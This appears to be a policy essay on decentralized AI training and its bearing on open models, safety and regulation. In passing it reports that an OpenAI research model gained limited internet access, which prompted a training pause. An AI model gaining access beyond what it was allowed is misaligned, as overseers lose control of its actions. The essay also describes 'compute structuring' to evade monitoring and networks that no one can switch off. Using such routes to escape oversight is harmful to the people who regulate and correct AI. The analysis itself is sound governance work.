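Epoch AI's estimate of the speed of the network that trained Covenant-72B also seems too high. Epoch put it at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. But Lidin and colleagues reported that an average of 17 participants contributed to each round, and their settings imply that each participant processed about 12 million tokens every 21 minutes. That comes to about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, more than 4,000 times slower than the same data centre.

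### Cheaper entry

Malhotra hopes ordinary people will lend their idle computers, but whether they can depends on the equipment a run requires. Cruz fairly objects that "almost no one can join" Covenant-72B. Its rules let anyone join, but a participant needs eight B200s, which cost about $50 an hour to rent. An Orion participant needs one older GPU, at $1.25 an hour.

Cruz's company competes with Covenant AI, and the comparison leaves out how much work each machine does. By a rough calculation from the two runs' reported speeds, a dollar bought about as much training in one as in the other. Splitting the model makes the smallest useful contribution much cheaper, which matters for participation, but it doesn't make the whole run cheaper.

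The most convincing example of wide participation comes from the company Pluralis Research. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer GPUs on internet connections, trained Pluralis-8B over 40 days. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The network was 63% as efficient as a central cluster of H100s, and the model learned almost as well as one trained in a single place. This is close to what Malhotra described, though Pluralis split the model rather than using DisTrO. The run is also one of the smaller ones in the table.

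### Who would hold the power?

Training with less communication helps large companies too. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reported in April that Google had trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. The new version of DiLoCo keeps training when part of the system fails, and it lets Google combine old and new chips and use spare capacity "wherever it sits". In a simulation of 2.4 million chips with frequent failures, a conventional run spent 40% of its time on useful work, even when it could shrink to avoid broken machines. Dividing the run into 16 independent units raised the share to 86%.

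This is distributed training under one owner. Epoch AI thinks frontier companies are unlikely to train over the public internet, because they can afford more efficient data centres. But they can use the same research to connect those data centres, so better algorithms alone won't close the gap. Outsiders can narrow it only if the methods let them add machines they couldn't otherwise use, and do so faster than the large companies build new ones.

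Pooling machines also leaves open who decides what they train. Nous chose Consilience's architecture, its training text and which languages to leave out, although it described Psyche as a way to create models that "aren't controlled by any single entity". It also announced the move to other models as its own decision. The contributors' main leverage was the ability to withdraw their machines.

Letting anyone join doesn't remove this control. In Covenant-72B, a program called a validator tested each participant's update on a small sample of text to see how much it improved the model, and chose which updates to use. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round and 16.9 had theirs accepted. Some filter like this is necessary when strangers can join, but whoever writes the scoring rule influences what the model learns. Pluralis-8B also had a single gatekeeper, a program called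 the Authorizer that checked newcomers' software and assigned them to parts of the model.

Covenant AI itself later accused Bittensor, the network Covenant-72B ran on, of false decentralization. Bittensor is a blockchain that pays people in tokens for AI work. When Covenant AI left in April 2026, its founder, Sam Dare, said that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves kept effective control of the network, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Dare alleged that Steeves had suspended the project's token payments and sold tokens to put pressure on it. Steeves denied having the power to suspend payments, The Block reported in *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. Whoever is right, spreading the machines across many owners had not settled who governed the network.

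A good reply to these objections is that participants can leave and take the model with them. Covenant AI published its finished model and intermediate versions under a licence that lets anyone build on them. A group that disliked its choices could take one of those versions and continue training it on different data. That limits what an organiser can impose, though the group would still have to find enough machines.

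Some newer designs give up this protection. Pluralis wants models whose full weights no participant holds, so that the model's value stays with the network that trained it and contributors can earn money from its use. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) develops the idea for both training and running a model. This could give people a stronger financial reason to contribute, since they have little reason to train something that everyone gets for free. But users could no longer run the model at home, and dissatisfied contributors could not copy it and leave. Control would depend almost entirely on the network's rules and on who can change them.

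### Is a weaker model enough?

Decentralized training could still be valuable without reaching the frontier. Epoch AI expects it could produce larger open models that trail the best ones, and that more efficient algorithms and chips would keep the gap from growing too large. Covenant-72B, a pooled run from 2026, gives some support for this. It scored 67.1% on MMLU with a little over half the compute of Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 65.6%. But Llama 2 came out in 2023, almost three years earlier.

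Whether that is enough depends on what the model is for. Malhotra first wanted personal access, and someone who wants a private assistant that no company can withdraw may be happy with an older standard of performance. Nous's later aim of counterbalancing concentrated power needs something much closer to the frontier, because a model that far behind does much less to balance a company or government whose systems can do work that it can't.

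Even for access, pooled training has to compete with simpler ways of making open models. In September 2026 the nonprofit project Marin began pretraining a model of 535 billion parameters, with 23 billion active for each token, on 18 trillion tokens. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) credits a gift of computing from the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife. By the usual formula, counting only active parameters, the full run would take about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B. Marin publishes its code, experiments and training logs as it works, so the public can see more of how the model is made than most companies allow.

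One donor therefore made possible a larger open run than any completed by the pooled networks in the table. That donor could decline to pay for the next one, much as Meta could stop publishing Llama. Pooled training would be most useful if such gifts and releases stopped. But a network needs time to attract contributors and learn to manage large runs, so it would have to grow while those alternatives are still better.

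## What would decentralized training mean for safety and governance?

Jeffrey Quesnelle thinks nobody can stop the AI race, according to the show notes of the podcast Raoul Pal the Journey Man. He wants to keep nation-states from controlling AI through a few chosen companies. Malhotra discussed the safety of open and closed models in Yang's *Hermes Co-Founder on Building an AI Agent That Improves Itself* (2026), an interview Yang introduced as a chat about "why open-source AI must win".

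If nobody can stop the race to build powerful AI, as Quesnelle assumes, a group that refuses to build it leaves it to others, and building it in the open at least shares it more widely. But that premise doesn't show that powerful AI would be safer in the hands of many groups than a few. Each new group that can train such a system is also one more that would have to agree to a pause.

### Do closed models leak anyway?

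Nous makes its fullest safety case in the unsigned essay *Open Source AI Ethics*, which also presents the company's political argument against exclusive control. The essay claims that "there is no such thing as closed source, only degrees of openness". It lists several hacks, including a 2024 data leak at Anthropic, and claims that over 90% of Fortune 100 companies have had breaches of sensitive data.

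The only AI company leak in the essay that involved a model was Mistral's. A company can leak customer records and still keep its best model's weights secret, so general breach statistics are weak evidence of how often weights leak.

A policy of release also differs from an occasional leak because it gives everyone the weights at once. A leak may come late or never, and a delay gives others time to prepare. Nobody can recall published weights the way a company can correct or withdraw a model it hosts. Nous could reply that secrecy favours the best thieves, and that publication at least gives defenders the same tools. That reply is strong if thieves regularly steal frontier weights, but one leaked Mistral model isn't much evidence that they do.

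The essay's argument about independent checking is better. Nous writes that without a model's weights, researchers cannot freely test it against dangerous prompts, and safety work depends on the discretion of "two or three corporations". Outsiders who have the weights can run tests that the developer would rather avoid, and can also study the model's internal workings.

Nous supports this by citing Linux, an open-source operating system whose community, it says, finds and fixes vulnerabilities more than 50% faster than private companies do. The comparison holds for finding problems but not for fixing them. Linux programmers can rewrite the faulty lines, and users want the update. A dangerous ability in a model doesn't come from a single faulty line that programmers can rewrite, and someone who wants that ability will keep the old copy.

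Outsiders can also check a model without its weights being public. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with their developers, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The arrangement depends on developers continuing to volunteer, which is close to Nous's complaint, but a law could require developers to give qualified testers access without putting the weights online.

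Finally, Nous argues that wide access prepares society. It suggests that many more people would now fall for doctored images if only Adobe and a few others had been able to use Photoshop in 2012. This is plausible, but Photoshop is closed-source software that Adobe sells, so the example supports broad access to a product, which a hosted chatbot also provides. Familiarity helps most against deception, because people who know that fakes exist are harder to fool. It helps much less against an attack on a power station's software.

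### Neutral alignment

Nous calls its models "neutrally aligned". According to TWiT's *Building Ethical, User-Aligned AI*, Quesnelle says this means that the user, rather than the company, decides a model's values and personality, mainly through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions. The Decoder described the Hermes 3 models as designed to follow instructions exactly and adapt to whatever worldview they are given. VentureBeat wrote that Hermes 4 would answer nearly any request, without the guardrails standard in commercial systems.

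Neutral alignment, in which a model adopts its user's values, can help a novelist who needs a convincing villain or a nurse who needs to ask which dose of a drug is lethal. But it is neutral only between users. If a user wants to defraud someone, neutral alignment gives no weight to the victim's values.

Nous designed RefusalBench to test how models respond to requests that chatbots commonly refuse. A model earns points for answering in most categories, but for refusing in a few, such as harm to children. Nous Research reported that Hermes 4.3 had the best result of any popular open or closed model at "being helpful and aligned to the user's values", and published all the answers and scores so others could check them.

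The result is good evidence that Hermes 4.3 refuses less, but it doesn't show whether the model is safe. A model could score high by answering harmless questions that other models needlessly refuse, or by giving useful help with crimes. The score also doesn't measure whether answers are correct or how much they would help someone who meant harm. A safety test would need to separate harmless answers from harmful ones and check how the model behaves as an agent, perhaps when it encounters instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page.

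Safeguards in closed models can fail too. Malhotra told Practical AI in 2024 that anybody "with the right words" could get around those of even the most censored models. That narrows the difference between open and closed models, at least as of 2024. But a company that hosts its model can quickly fix a weakness for every user or close an abuser's account, and Nous can do neither once someone has downloaded Hermes.

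Any company with open weights and modest hardware can train a model to refuse less without pooling computers. Nous also made a version of Hermes 4.3 on a central cluster. The safety debate about open weights is therefore largely separate from the debate about decentralized training, which concerns who can produce a model in the first place and who can stop them.

### What does one more model add?

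Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, propose judging decentralized AI by its marginal risk, a test they take from Kapoor and colleagues. A model's marginal risk is the harm it makes possible beyond the harm people could already do with other tools, including existing models. Kryś, Sharma and Egan take no position on whether decentralized AI is good overall.

Nous makes a rough version of this argument in its essay. It writes that information about weapons is already in search engines and books, and that a chatbot is no more likely to turn someone into a bioterrorist than a celebrity cookbook is to turn someone into a top chef. It is fair not to blame a model for repeating a textbook. But a book can't work out why a reader's last attempt failed, and an agent can do some of the work itself. Nous promotes Hermes Agent for its ability to carry out tasks,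 which is hard to reconcile with treating language models as reference books.

By this test, the pooled pretraining runs so far add almost no risk. Covenant-72B performs about as well as a Llama model from 2023, and a person planning harm could download a much stronger model from Alibaba. Kryś and colleagues conclude that governments may not need to intervene if decentralized AI stays well behind the frontier and defences improve.

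The baseline changes with each release. A model may add little to the one before it while the series adds a great deal, so a regulator who compared each model only with last month's might never find a reason to object. The comparison also needs a fixed starting point.

### Why regulators watch data centres

Compute governance means regulating AI through the chips and data centres needed to train and run it. Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, explains that this approach is appealing because large training runs use enough power to be noticeable, governments can restrict the sale of advanced chips, and the number of operations can be measured and roughly indicates a model's abilities. Algorithms and data are much harder to see or withhold.

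Kryś and colleagues put the power demand of the largest training runs well above 100 megawatts, which is about what 80,000 households use. If each of Pluralis-8B's 330 nodes drew half a kilowatt, the run would have needed about 165 kilowatts, spread over many addresses. No electricity company would notice that load, but a run that small is also of little concern to a regulator.

Cloud companies can see more. They already record who rents which chips and for how long, and Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But researchers measured that accuracy with cooperative customers, and it falls when a run is split between providers.

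Low-communication training can undermine rules written when training needed fast links. Executive Order 14110, issued in the United States in 2023 and revoked by the next administration in January 2025, set reporting requirements for clusters that exceeded 10²⁰ operations per second and had links faster than 100 gigabits per second. DisTrO and DiLoCo are designed to work without fast links between sites, so a large pooled run could fall outside such a rule even if its total computing power were well over the limit.

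### What if nobody can switch it off?

Kryś and colleagues describe three main risks. The first is the spread of capabilities, especially if companies such as Meta and Alibaba stop publishing weights and pooled networks become the main source of open models. Kryś and colleagues expect post-training to move to these networks most easily, because it tolerates limited communication. Hermes 4.3, which Nous post-trained on Psyche, supports this expectation.

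Both distributed and decentralized training could also make large training runs harder to detect. An organisation that wanted to avoid oversight could divide a run so that no single cloud provider saw its full size. Kryś and colleagues call this "compute structuring". Low-communication methods make it more practical, though they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it. To detect it, they suggest combining identity checks on cloud customers, workload monitoring and mechanisms built into chips, but they describe this work as preliminary. They expect detection to be hard unless cloud providers share information.

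The loss of an off-switch is more specific to decentralized training. Someone who downloads open weights still needs specialised chips to run a powerful model at scale, and those chips are usually in large data centres that a government can reach. In a true peer-to-peer network, participants coordinate the work among themselves, so if one machine fails or a court orders its owner to disconnect it, the others continue. Kryś and colleagues report that people who work on decentralized AI recognise the problem but have no clear solution.

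No current network is quite like that. Nous ended Consilience early and Macrocosmos stopped Orion-100B, so each run had a company that could shut it down and that a government could have found. The risk grows as these projects approach their stated goal of having no such company. Reaching that goal would best fulfil Malhotra's hopes for dispersed power, but it is also what most worries regulators.

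Kryś and colleagues grant that wider access could protect people and countries from political and economic disempowerment. They also see an advantage for private data, such as medical or vehicle records. Its owners could help train a model without handing the data to a central company or sending it abroad.

Psyche doesn't currently offer that second benefit, because it assigns the training text to its nodes. Private data would also make Nous's unsolved verification problem harder, since a second node can't repeat the first node's work without the same data.

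Kryś and colleagues still expect compute and export controls to matter. Low-communication methods let people use scattered chips, but they don't reduce the number of operations needed to train a model. The need for fast memory, which accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips, also keeps many participants out. Kryś and colleagues suggest that export rules pay more attention to memory and to the connections inside each node. Each participant in Covenant-72B, for example, needed eight B200s, the sort of chip that export controls are meant to restrict.

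### Who is the developer of a pooled model?

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a higher threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP. Their main duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to The Paypers' article *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

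No pooled pretraining run has come near these limits. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the European threshold and less than a hundredth of the American one. Even Consilience would have used just under half the European figure if Nous had completed all 20 trillion tokens. At Covenant's speed, a network would need about four and a half years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and 45 years to reach 10²⁶. Epoch AI doubts that decentralized training will catch up this decade, which suggests that lawmakers have some time to adapt the laws.

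If a pooled run did cross a threshold, someone would be legally responsible for it. Under the AI Act, the provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, even free of charge. SB 53 covers anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of," a frontier model. Nous seems to fit both definitions for Consilience, because it chose the data and the architecture, started the run and published the result. People who lend GPUs seem much less like developers, though the word "trained" in SB 53 could arguably cover them.

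The definitions work less well for a network without an organiser. Thousands of people might each contribute a small share under rules that no single contributor wrote. The coordinator might be a program on a blockchain, which can't assess risks or pay a fine. A regulator could pursue whoever proposed the run or whoever hosts the finished weights, but possibly neither controls the training.

The revenue test creates a different gap. It exempts small companies from the main American duties, on the reasonable assumption that they can't afford frontier training. In a pooled run, though, contributors supply the hardware, so an organiser with little revenue could in principle direct a very large run and still be exempt.

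All these laws also rely on developers' own figures. Ansari finds that neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical way to verify how much compute a run used. Meters built into chips could help, but he cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. Psyche's public blockchain helps a little because it records who took part and when, but it doesn't prove what they computed.

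### Can anyone pause?

Two events in 2026 count against the strongest version of Quesnelle's claim. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

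These pauses show that a leading company can stop for a while, but not that all of them would stop together. OpenAI had resumed frontier training almost two months before Anthropic announced its delay. During an earlier OpenAI pause on large-scale reinforcement learning, The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM Highlights* included a call for Anthropic to show solidarity. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Quesnelle could still say that the race continues despite these pauses.

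Governments can also force a stop. Liron Shapira welcomed an American government ban on Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026 because it showed that "we can actually pause AI", though he called the reason for the ban "boneheaded". It is clear who must obey a ban like that, and a company with central control can act on it quickly. OpenAI says it can now halt a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

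The organisers of today's pooled runs could also obey such an order. But contributors are free to take a published intermediate version of the model and continue training it. This protects them from an organiser who makes bad choices, and it would also let them keep training if the organiser decided to pause.
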